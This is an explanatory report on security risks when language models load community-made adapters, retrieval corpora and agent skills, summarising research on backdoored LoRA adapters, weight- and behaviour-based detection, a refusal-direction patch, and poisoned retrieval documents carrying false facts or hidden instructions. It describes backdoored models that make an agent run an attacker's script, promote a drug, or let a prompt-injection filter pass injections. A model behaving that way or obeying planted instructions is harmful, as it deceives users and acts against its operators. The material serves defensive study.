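# Supply chain risks when language models load community-contributed knowledge modules

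## What knowledge modules are and how models load them

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its makers set by training it on a very large body of writing. Few organisations can afford this training, so most users start from a base model, a general model that someone else has trained, and add parts to it. A knowledge module is a separately made part that changes a model's knowledge or behaviour when loaded. Companies build some modules for themselves. Hobbyists, students, start-ups and anonymous account holders build others and publish them on hubs, which are public sites where anyone can download a module by name.

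Programmers have worked this way for decades. Most applications contain packages written by people their developers have never met. All the people and services whose work ends up in the finished product are usually called its "supply chain", and an error or attack at one point in the chain can reach everyone further down. With language models, a module can do damage even if it contains no code.

### What each kind of module changes

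An adapter is a small file of numbers that the software adds to the base model's weights, changing how the model answers. An adapter might make the model write in the style of a legal clerk or improve its Hungarian.

A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that a system searches when a question comes in, passing the best matches to the model with the question. This changes the text the model reads but leaves its weights unchanged. An agent skill also works through text. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or an email account, and a skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a task. Unlike a corpus, a skill contains text its author wrote for the agent to follow, and any scripts it includes are ordinary programs.

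A specialist model is a model or sub-model trained for one field. Developers can merge it with other models by combining their weights, or keep it separate and add a router, which decides which model handles each input. With a router, the module changes which model answers. FlexOlmo, a design of this kind, joins expert modules that different data owners train separately.

Real systems mix these methods. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveys 62 research systems that run many variants of one base model, mostly adapters. One of them, MoLoRA, picks an adapter for each token (a word or word fragment). Another, DyMerge-LoRA, merges several adapters while a request is running. A single answer may therefore depend on adapters made by several strangers, in a combination that nobody has tested and no hub hosts as a file.

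The kind of module matters for security because "poisoning" a module, or making it harmful through its content, works differently for each kind. Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the word is insufficient on its own, since what is poisoned may be training data, a corpus, a tool description or an agent's memory. A poisoned adapter takes part in every answer while it is active and nobody can read it, whereas a person can read a poisoned document in a corpus, which has an effect only when a search retrieves it.

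### The arithmetic of an adapter

Nearly all public adapters use one method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, adjusts every number in them. LoRA freezes the original matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The adapted matrix is

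W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that the adapter's author sets. The fraction α/r fixes how strongly the change counts. With the sample settings in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide from the company that runs the best-known hub, r is 8 and α is 32, so the software multiplies BA by four. Training starts with B at zero, which means that an untrained adapter changes nothing.

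A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8 percent of the original.

The low rank saves storage, but a small file is not evidence of a small effect. Multiplying B by A produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which can change every one of the 16.8 million numbers in W. The low rank restricts the change to at most 16 independent directions, but it doesn't limit how many numbers change or by how much.

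Public adapters look much like the example. On 24 November 2026 Kliukovkin listed the public adapters of seven widely used base models and could read valid LoRA settings for 7,051 of them. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven main matrices in each block of the network. The median adapter file for a base model with eight billion weights was 160 MiB. That is about 42 million numbers at the usual four bytes each, or half a percent of the base model's weights.

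The method became popular because it saves storage. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

An operator can either merge an adapter into the base model, which means computing W′ once and running the result like any other model, or leave W unchanged and compute the adapter's contribution separately. The second method lets many adapters share one base model. An operator who merges an adapter and keeps its file can subtract it later, but someone who downloads an already merged model from a hub has no separate adapter to subtract or inspect.

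An adapter is also specific to one base model, because B and A were trained to modify that model's W. Hubs do not reliably match adapters to the right base. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 adapters at random from hub searches for two model families, and only six passed its checks for the intended base. Of those that loaded at all, 66 percent targeted a different base, and a further 18 percent had weights so close to zero that they had almost no effect. Many of the mismatched adapters may work well on the base they were made for, so the result reflects problems with search and labelling more than with quality. A module's name and search tags are therefore weak evidence of what it contains.

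### From the author to a running system

Suppose a retired veterinarian trains an adapter that answers questions about drug doses for farm animals, and a rural clinic wants to use it.

The veterinarian's software saves the weights in one file and the settings, such as the rank and the name of the base model, in another. These files can be small. The weights take up 6.3 megabytes in an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the guide to the company's adapter library. At this step the clinic is trusting the veterinarian's honesty and competence, as well as the sources of the training data, which the veterinarian may never have checked line by line.

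Next, the veterinarian uploads both files to a hub. The Hugging Face Hub keeps each module in a repository, a folder with a record of every change. At this step, the clinic trusts the hub to deliver the files the author uploaded and to keep other people out of the author's account. It also trusts the author to keep the account's password secure.

The clinic's programmer then requests the adapter by name through a loading library, usually Transformers, which Hugging Face also maintains. The library reads the name of the base model from the adapter's settings file, downloads that model and applies the adapter to it. This is convenient, but unless the programmer overrides this choice, the adapter's author also selects the base model. The clinic then depends on the base model's publisher and the library's developers as well as the adapter's author.

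The serving software, which comes last, keeps the model in memory and answers requests. Several such programs, including the widely used vLLM, can load and remove adapters while running, and according to Kliukovkin, NVIDIA's NIM checks for new adapters at a set interval. None of the 62 research systems in that survey addresses whether to admit an untrusted adapter. The vet who asks about a sick cow trusts whoever set up the system and has probably never heard of adapters.

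A corpus or a skill goes through the same process in fewer steps, because the system can use the text as it is. In all these cases, the parties tend to rely on one another, so each can reasonably believe that another has checked the module. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern on model hubs, where users rely on the platform's defaults and on download counts, platforms rely on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to verify and isolate their uploads.

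### Fetching by name and pinning

A name on a hub refers to whatever its owner has put there most recently. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the library takes the latest version on the repository's main branch unless the programmer specifies a different branch, a tag (a label such as "v1.0") or a commit hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A commit hash identifies the state of a whole repository in the same way.

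Pinning means requesting one exact version, which requires the hash. An owner can move a branch or tag to new files at any time, but in practice nobody can put different files behind the same hash.

*Silent Injection*, a security study by reddotrocket, examined the top 50,000 open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Transformers. Ninety-nine percent of these load models without pinning an exact version. The figure measures exposure, not harm, and much of the code is presumably tutorials and experiments, but it clearly shows that people keep the default of not pinning.

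There are good reasons not to pin. A clinic that pins the dose adapter will not receive the veterinarian's corrections until someone reviews the new version and changes the hash, and small clinics do not employ anyone to do this. Pinning also suits some modules badly, because a corpus of current drug recalls is useless if it isn't updated. It is also easy to pin incompletely. A programmer who pins the adapter but lets the library fetch the base model by name has fixed only half a percent of the weights, and the rest can still change. Finally, a pin preserves whatever was in the repository when the version was chosen, including any faults.

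### Poisoning, hijacking and silent update

Poisoning a module means making it harmful through its training data, weights or documents. For example, an employee of a drug manufacturer might contribute sample questions and answers to the veterinarian's training set. The adapter would still give correct doses, but it would recommend the manufacturer's drug whenever that drug works as well as a competitor's.

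Hijacking means taking over a name, account or release process that users already trust. For example, a stranger could get into the veterinarian's account and upload a different adapter under the old name. The page, reviews and download count would remain, making the stranger's adapter look trustworthy.

A silent update is a change to a module that reaches existing users without their approving the new version. It can happen without an attacker. Suppose the veterinarian retrains the adapter on a newer handbook that gives doses per kilogram instead of per pound. Clinics that fetch the adapter by name receive the new version when their server next restarts, and nobody there knows that the units have changed.

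An actual attack may well combine all of these, with a hijacker uploading poisoned content that silent updates then carry to existing users. The terms are still worth separating because the remedies differ. Pinning protects a clinic that chose its version before the hijacking, but not if that version was already poisoned. A signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key approved a file, can expose a hijacker who lacks the key but not an author who signs a bad module.

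Some attackers don't need to break into a system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list adapter distribution as a separate type of attacker access, in which the attacker publishes a tampered adapter on an open platform for others to download and merge. Siddiq and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which someone copies a harmless model, alters its code and presents the copy as an improved version. They also consider tampering on the way to the user, including changes to the copy that a computer keeps after the first download. A hash would reveal such tampering if the software recomputed it at each load.

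### Running code and changing behaviour

People use "malicious model" for two very different things. One is a file that runs an attacker's commands on the computer that opens it. It can steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine, even if the model never answers a question. The other is a file that contains only numbers or text and opens normally, but makes the model behave badly afterwards, harming whoever acts on its answers.

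Malicious code and bad behaviour in an adapter require different inspections. A scanner can search code for known malicious patterns, but an adapter's bad behaviour is spread over about 42 million numbers, none of which is suspicious on its own. A clean malware scan is therefore evidence that loading the file won't harm the computer, but it doesn't test how the adapter affects the model's answers.

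Li and colleagues divide the behavioural side further, into backdoors and safety alignment drift. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The model otherwise acts normally. Safety alignment drift is a general departure from the model's original safety policy that needs no trigger, and the model may refuse too little or too much. In their tests, purely harmless training samples were enough to compromise the safety training of some models, so a user cannot infer from a module's misbehaviour alone that someone intended it.

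Agents weaken the distinction between code and behaviour, because a model that can run commands may run harmful ones even when no file contains malicious code. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. An agent skill may pose both risks, since its folder can contain scripts that do harm directly and instructions that lead the agent to do harm.

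### Why some weight files can run code

A file of numbers can run code if it was saved with pickle, the Python language's standard way of saving objects to disk. Pickle was for years the default for PyTorch, the leading toolkit for building neural networks. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call any function on the computer. Because of this danger, Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load such files only from people and organisations they trust. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

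Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that possibility. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file as a plain header, which acts as a table of contents, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no place for instructions. The program that opens the file copies the numbers into memory, and it rejects headers above 100 megabytes so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's resources.

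In 2023 Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI paid for an outside audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it found some imprecision in the format's specification. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the auditors' report, does include one route to running code, in the utility that converts older PyTorch files, which is unsurprising because the utility has to open the unsafe format.

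A safe weight format covers only the weights. Some models have an unusual internal design that the Transformers library cannot run without extra Python code from the model's author. Transformers runs that code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code", and the code then has the same powers as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms. Leaving the setting off is sensible but has not always been enough. In 2026, SecurityBrief UK reported on a flaw in Transformers that put users at risk even with the setting off. People downloaded the affected versions an estimated 232 million times over six months.

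A safe file format does not restrict how a module changes the model's behaviour. An adapter in safetensors format cannot run a command when it loads, but it can still alter every answer the model gives.

### The size of the hubs

Siddiq and colleagues put the number of models on the Hugging Face Hub at around 2.1 million in January 2026. By December, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed more than 3 million models, over a million datasets and 2 million small applications. Models are added too quickly for any staff to review by hand, and much of the growth consists of new versions of existing models. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day through July.

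Use is far more concentrated than supply. In Kliukovkin's census, 1 percent of the adapters received 30 percent of the previous month's downloads, and ten authors had published 32 percent of the whole sample. Downloads were even more concentrated in an older snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, cited in the same paper, where the top tenth received 94.2 percent. The two figures cover different sets of adapters and different periods, and a download is not the same as a user. But both suggest that an attacker who took over one of the few popular accounts would reach far more people than one who published a thousand unknown modules.

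## Experiments on single adapters

An attacker who cannot take over a popular account has to get strangers to download something new. This is difficult with a base model, because Meta, Alibaba and others give away well-tested ones, and few people have reason to prefer one from an anonymous account. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that adapters are easier to spread because they are quick to download, easy to swap, and may do a job that no large company offers. One of their examples is role-play, in which a model speaks as a particular fictional character. There are so many characters that someone who wants an obscure one often has to choose between a stranger's adapter and none.

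On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the adapters shared on Hugging Face for four popular base models. Llama-2-7B had 1,909, Mistral-7B-Instruct 936, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 850 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 848, and 95 percent of the total used LoRA. A plain search for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. These figures show how many adapters are available, but not how many people load adapters from authors they don't know. Users clearly have favourites, but in Kliukovkin's census most downloads still went to adapters outside the top 1 percent, and the argument seems broadly right.

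### What the backdoored adapters did

In *The Philosopher's Stone* (NDSS 2025), Dong, Xue and colleagues tested what a backdoored adapter could make an agent do. They gave a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights access to a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address when a user asked it to install a popular code editor. The script in the experiment was harmless. Real users would not type the trigger request word for word, so the researchers had another model rephrase it in 100 ways. In the most effective configuration, the agent ran the script for 86 percent of the rephrased requests and for none of 100 unrelated commands.

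The attack was less reliable in a similar test with email, where the same method failed completely and a cruder one produced phishing messages in at most 63 percent of cases.

Dong and colleagues also tested a scheme similar to the drug manufacturer's in the veterinary example. Their adapter for a Chinese medical chatbot recommended an invented drug in more than 92.5 percent of triggered prompts. Without a trigger, their adapters produced the attacker's text in under 1 percent of answers. Thirty volunteers compared answers from clean and backdoored models and slightly preferred the backdoored ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the largest loss was about 4 points out of 100.

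A malicious adapter reaches only the people who want that adapter, so Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could train a backdoor once and then combine it with many adapters made by other people. This worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with a small loss in ordinary performance. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, the base model scored 70, a clean adapter raised the score to 88, and the backdoored version raised it to 85. Someone trying the backdoored version would have seen a large improvement and no sign of trouble. On programming problems, however, the backdoor lowered the adapter's score by more than a fifth, which an attentive user might notice. The method was also less reliable on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the attack success rate for the commonsense adapters was 73 percent.

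Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, attacked six adapters published by other people, without access to the original training data. Attackers would often lack this data. In the researchers' survey, about 89 percent of adapters either came without training data or used public datasets, although that figure combines two very different cases. Among the four adapters with the fullest results, ordinary performance rose for two and fell by at most 1.4 points for the others. The attack succeeded 67 to 82 percent of the time.

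False triggers were the weak point. The chatbot and the medical adviser showed the attacker's behaviour on about a third of the inputs that contained no trigger. A medical adviser that advertises one brand to a third of its ordinary patients will eventually attract attention. When the researchers aimed for the highest possible success instead, they reached 86 to 96 percent, but the chatbot then misbehaved on 75 percent of trigger-free inputs. An attack success rate therefore means little without the false trigger rate, since a model that always misbehaves would score 100 percent.

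Chen and colleagues also adapted one of Dong and colleagues' methods to the same adapters. It succeeded in 21 to 64 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent in some of the original tests. Weaker tuning may explain part of the gap, since researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to tune a competing one. Still, the gap suggests that a published success rate may not hold for other models, tasks or settings.

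In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) put a backdoor in an adapter that turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system follow an outsider's instructions. The backdoor made the filter pass an injection as harmless if a certain phrase came before it. Twenty-five poisoned examples alongside 546 clean ones were enough for a 100 percent success rate, and they did not change the filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ten poisoned examples had no measurable effect.

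An attack on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B reached a success rate of 96 percent with only 15 poisoned examples. Dong and colleagues also found the smallest LLaMA model harder to attack than the larger ones. None of the models in these experiments had more than 33 billion weights, so the results may understate the risk for larger models, though two comparisons are weak evidence.

The table gives ordinary performance and attack success in percent. Each task has its own measure, so the performance figures can be compared only within a row.

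| Study and task | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, commonsense reasoning (Llama 3.1 8B) | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, medical exam questions (Llama 3.1 8B) | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, programming (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, judging unsafe text | 93.1 | 95.4 | 82.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | 83.0 | 81.6 | 78.2 |
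| Chen and colleagues, masking personal data | 95.7 | 96.3 | 76.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, medical advice | 64.9 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Lelle, filtering prompt injections (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | 95.7 | 95.7 | 100 |

A backdoor may respond to more than the phrase the attacker chose. Lelle's trigger cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96 percent of the time, but citations of other technical standards in the same format did so only 17 percent of the time. The model had tied the behaviour to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalization.

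It is hard to predict which token a backdoored model will learn to respond to. With the same trigger phrase, a backdoor in Llama 3.2 1B responded to almost any opening that began with the word "per". Another trigger, built from common English words, still worked after small changes in wording but not with any other kind of phrase tested. A defender who has analyzed one backdoored adapter therefore cannot work out what the next one will respond to.

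### Detection from the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that looks for backdoors in an adapter's weights without running the model, which is useful when nobody knows the trigger. They reasoned that a backdoor is a very simple rule (on this input, give that output), so it should leave a simple pattern in the weights.

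The detector starts from BA, the grid of changes that the adapter adds to one of the base model's matrices. Any such grid is a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 of them, written σ₁ to σ₁₆ from strongest to weakest. The detector computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, √(σ₁² + … + σ₁₆²), known as the Frobenius norm
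- the concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆), which is the strongest pattern's share of the total
- the entropy, H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ is each pattern's share of the total; it is high when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis of the grid's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

If all 16 singular values are equal, E is 1/16, or about 0.06, and H is 2.77, its highest possible value. If one singular value is 10 and the other fifteen are 1, E rises to 10/25 = 0.4 and H falls to 2.30. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to look more like the second case.

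The detector repeats the calculation for four matrices in one layer of the network. These belong to the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to the words before it. The result is a list x of 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines them into a score

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from a set of adapters that the researchers had already labelled as clean or poisoned. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

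An earlier abstract of the same work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97 percent accuracy on 500 adapters of Llama-3.2-3B (400 clean and 100 poisoned), with false alarms for fewer than 2 percent of the clean ones. In the fuller paper, the researchers used 500 adapters to set up a detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). They then tested each detector on 100 new adapters, 50 of them clean, and found no errors. This is impressive, but a detector that raises false alarms for 5 or 6 percent of clean adapters would still raise none on 50 clean ones about one time in twenty.

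A larger worry is that the test adapters were very similar to the training adapters. The researchers made them all, using the same two triggers in both sets. The adapters also changed only the four attention matrices of a single layer, whereas most public adapters change all seven main matrices in every block.

Lelle's results give further reason for doubt. Lelle tested many statistics and reported how often each would score a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. Measures of concentration reached only 52 to 64 percent, while the average size of the change reached 98 percent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse, with 75 to 83 percent for concentration and 57 to 61 percent for size.

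The two studies' results may differ because they examined different parts of the network. Lelle took one matrix type in the feed-forward part and, across four neighbouring layers, replaced its output with that of a clean adapter. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 73 percent to 3 percent. The same replacement in an attention matrix never brought the rate below 47 percent. The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built does not examine the feed-forward part.

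Dong and colleagues plotted the largest singular values of their own backdoored adapters beside those of public ones. The backdoored adapters formed a tight cluster, but clean adapters trained with the same settings fell into it too. The singular values reflected how the researchers trained their adapters and contained no usable sign of the backdoor. Any weight-based detector could have the same fault if its developers build it using adapters they trained themselves, and testing it on more such adapters would not reveal the fault.

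### Detection from behaviour

The alternative is to run the adapter and see what it does. Lelle took prompt injections that the filter ought to catch and put 21 different phrases in front of them, one at a time. For each phrase p, the success rate r(p) is the share of injections that the filter then passes as harmless. The test statistic is the difference between the most effective phrase and the average one:

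gap = max r(p) − mean r(p)

An irrelevant opening phrase should not affect a clean filter, so its gap should be close to zero. A backdoored filter should have a large gap if one of the phrases activates its backdoor. A threshold of 0.025 perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones, even when the list of phrases left out the actual trigger, as long as it still contained other RFC citations.

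With every RFC citation removed, the test found 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters. The five it missed had backdoors that worked only part of the time. For the trigger built from common words, the gap statistic failed entirely when the list contained no related phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of including one.

Lelle also built a weight-based detector, which compares how strongly the adapter changes each of 196 matrices. It too separated the 34 adapters perfectly, and it caught the ones that the behavioural test had missed. But the lowest poisoned value was only about 1 percent above the highest clean one, and the four clean adapters differed from each other by more than that. A clean adapter trained for longer, or on other data, might well be classified as poisoned.

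The behavioural threshold worked without adjustment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.016, almost the same as the 0.015 on the smaller model, and the poisoned adapters had gaps from 0.38 to 0.85. The weight-based statistic dropped from perfect separation to 65 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B, close to chance. Even on the original model, its threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

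The gap is a difference between shares of wrong answers, which mean the same thing for every model. The size of a weight change, however, depends on the base model, the rank and the random numbers from which training starts. On Qwen 2.5 7B, those random numbers affected the statistic more than the poison did. A value is therefore suspicious only in comparison with clean adapters of the same kind, which someone has to collect or train for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had to do the same. Their most informative single statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

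Behavioural testing looks like the better choice on this evidence, but Lelle's filter was unusually easy to test because it gives one of two answers and the tester knows which is wrong. A chatbot can go wrong in many more ways. Dong and colleagues scanned their chatbots with 600 prompts from four language models, and favoured the defender by assuming that the defender already knew what kind of request triggered the backdoor. For most adapters, at most 1 percent of the prompts produced the attacker's text, which was close to the rate for ordinary questions. The best result was 22 hits out of 600. Those 22 prompts had similar wording, so a defender could have searched further from there, but only after noticing that the hits were odd.

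### Repairing an adapter without knowing the trigger

A user who suspects that an adapter has a backdoor might try to remove the backdoor with more training on clean data, but this works badly. Dong and colleagues trained backdoored adapters on clean data for up to twice as many steps as the original training, and the attack's success rate stayed high.

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct the model's internal activity while it runs instead of changing the adapter's weights. They first feed harmful and harmless requests to the base model and record the average activity for each group in every late layer. The difference between the two averages is the "refusal direction", roughly the internal signal that separates requests the model should refuse from requests it should answer. They then repeat the measurement with the adapter loaded. In their tests, backdoored adapters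 shifted this direction much more than a clean one did.

While the model is answering, the patch adds a correction to the activity h in each of the last eight layers:

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction at right angles to b, both scaled to length one. The patch pushes the model back towards refusing what the base model would have refused. It takes less than 20 seconds to prepare and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

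Huo and colleagues tested the patch against five known backdoor attacks on adapters for mathematics problems. The average attack success rate fell from 77 to 39 percent on Llama-3-8B, from 74 to 40 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78 to 50 percent on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by at most about two points. Three existing defences, including further training and pruning, barely changed the success rate. The patch was less effective on commonsense questions, where the success rate on Mistral-7B fell only from 79 to 71 percent.

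The patch is clearly better than the alternatives, but attacks still succeed four times in ten, so it does little to stop an attacker who can try again. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the patch and trains the adapter to keep the refusal direction in place. Against this attacker, the patch reduced attack success by a relative average of 22 percent, down from 56 percent.

All five attacks were jailbreaks, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. A patch that strengthens refusal is a natural remedy for these. It is much less clear why it would help with the veterinary adapter that favours one manufacturer's drug, because the base model would not refuse to recommend a drug. However, the patch changed accuracy on clean adapters by less than two points, so an operator could apply it to every third-party adapter without first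 deciding which ones to suspect.

### From test sets to a public hub

Half of the adapters in the test set of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were poisoned, as were 30 of the 34 in Lelle's experiments. The share on a hub is presumably far smaller, which makes false alarms matter more. Suppose that 7 adapters in a collection of 7,000 contain a backdoor, and that a detector finds all 7 but also flags 2 percent of the clean ones. The operator then has to investigate about 147 adapters, of which 140 are harmless. This assumes that the 2 percent figure holds for the varied adapters on a hub, which neither study measured. Lelle had four clean adapters for the main model, all for the same task.

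The attackers in these tests were also mostly unaware of the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew their method could try to spread the malicious change more evenly over the matrices. They expect this would make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test that, and they leave open whether the detector would still work. Whether any inspection of weights could withstand a well-informed attacker is partly a theoretical question. Because each of these detectors examines one adapter at a time, none of the tests covers adapters that are harmful only together.

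The experiments also do not measure how often anyone publishes a backdoored adapter. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on the company's advice, searched a public platform where AI vulnerabilities are reported, but found no reported case of a trojaned adapter. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor of the kind they built appears in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary answers, and usually nobody else checks the output when people run adapters on their own computers.

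## Experiments on retrieval corpora and shared documentation

A retrieval corpus is easier to inspect than an adapter but also easier to attack. A poisoned adapter has no effect until other people choose to download it, whereas a corpus that draws on a public wiki, a forum or a web crawl may take in a false page with the rest of the content.

### What a poisoned document has to achieve

Suppose the clinic with the dose adapter also gives its system a corpus of drug leaflets and forum posts. A vet asks how many days a farmer must discard a cow's milk after a certain antibiotic. A false document in the corpus does no harm unless the search returns it and the model then believes or obeys it. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual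 name for answering questions from a corpus.) The chance that an attack works is the product of two probabilities:

P(attack works) = P(search returns the document) × P(model follows it, once returned)

Many studies measure only one of the two, so a rate of 100 percent for retrieval does not mean that every answer is wrong.

Older search methods score a document by the words it shares with the question. Newer ones use a dense retriever, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system passes the best-scoring documents, often five or ten, to the language model. Neither method checks whether a document is true. A leaflet that gives four days and a forgery that gives zero are about the same subject, so they score almost alike.

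A poisoned document may contain a false fact, such as the wrong number of days, which the model repeats. It may instead contain a hidden instruction to the model, for example to recommend a certain supplier or, if the model is an agent, to run a command. A third kind stops the model from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call these "blocker documents" in *Machine Against the RAG* (2025). The distinction matters for defence because comparing a document with other sources can expose a wrong number but won't reveal that a command is harmful.

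### Five texts among millions

The usual starting point is PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues released in 2024. For each question they targeted, they inserted five texts that all supported the same wrong answer. One of their corpora was Natural Questions, a standard test set built on Wikipedia, which contains 2,681,468 passages. The inserted share is therefore

5 / 2,681,468 ≈ 0.0000019

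or about 0.00019 percent, one passage in 536,000. The attack success rate was 97 percent, according to Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*.

The small fraction is a little misleading because it applies to only one question. An attacker who wants to control the answers to a thousand questions needs 5,000 texts, or 0.19 percent of the corpus. Nearly all of the other 2.7 million passages are also about something else, so the five texts only have to rank above the handful that deal with the same question.

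The 97 percent success rate also depends on what counts as success. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output. Qian measured a 48 percent success rate after repeating the attack on a smaller corpus, with one text per question instead of five, and having GPT-4 judge whether the output endorsed the false answer.

### How often the search returns planted texts

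Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only retrieval. They used 623 questions and two small scientific and medical collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). For each question, they added five texts aimed at it, which made up 0.10 percent of SciFact or 0.14 percent of NFCorpus.

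They scored the results with nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents come first. For three classical search methods, the score fell by 40 to 62 percent. At least one planted text reached the top ten for every question on SciFact and for 82 to 91 percent of questions on NFCorpus. A modern dense retriever, BGE-small, did no better. Its score on SciFact fell from 0.71 to 0.27, and planted texts reached its top ten for every question in both collections.

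When Sung and colleagues combined two of the classical methods on SciFact, a single planted text was enough to appear in the top ten for every question. Additional planted texts mostly pushed genuine documents down or out of the top ten. Even with five planted texts, some genuine evidence remained in the top ten for 55 percent of the questions. The model would often have received both true and false information, and the researchers did not test which it would have used.

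The attacker in the main test knew the exact question, which favors the attacker because real users phrase things in many ways. On 162 longer questions, an attacker who knew only about a fifth of the significant words still got a planted text into the top ten results 39.5 percent of the time, and one who knew two fifths did so 89.5 percent of the time.

Sung and colleagues also added hidden instructions to some of the planted texts. With BGE-small on SciFact, this hardly changed the ranking (a score of 0.271 instead of 0.269). The search ranks documents by what they are about and retrieves any instructions they contain along with the rest of the text.

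### Larger corpora

A planted text might be less likely to be retrieved from a large corpus than from one of a few thousand documents. Qian tested this with corpora of up to 21 million passages and one poisoned document per question, written to read like ordinary prose. The table gives the share of questions for which the poisoned document reached the top ten, and the share for which the model endorsed the attacker's answer.

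| Passages in the corpus | Poisoned document in top ten (%) | Attacker's answer endorsed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 million | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| 10 million | 77.8 | 46.2 |
| 21 million | 74.2 | 41.5 |

A corpus 210 times as large reduced the attack's success by less than a third. The share of endorsed answers fell faster than the share of retrieved documents, probably because a larger corpus contains more genuine passages that contradict the false one. A larger corpus therefore provides only a little protection, and a clinic with a few thousand leaflets has even less.

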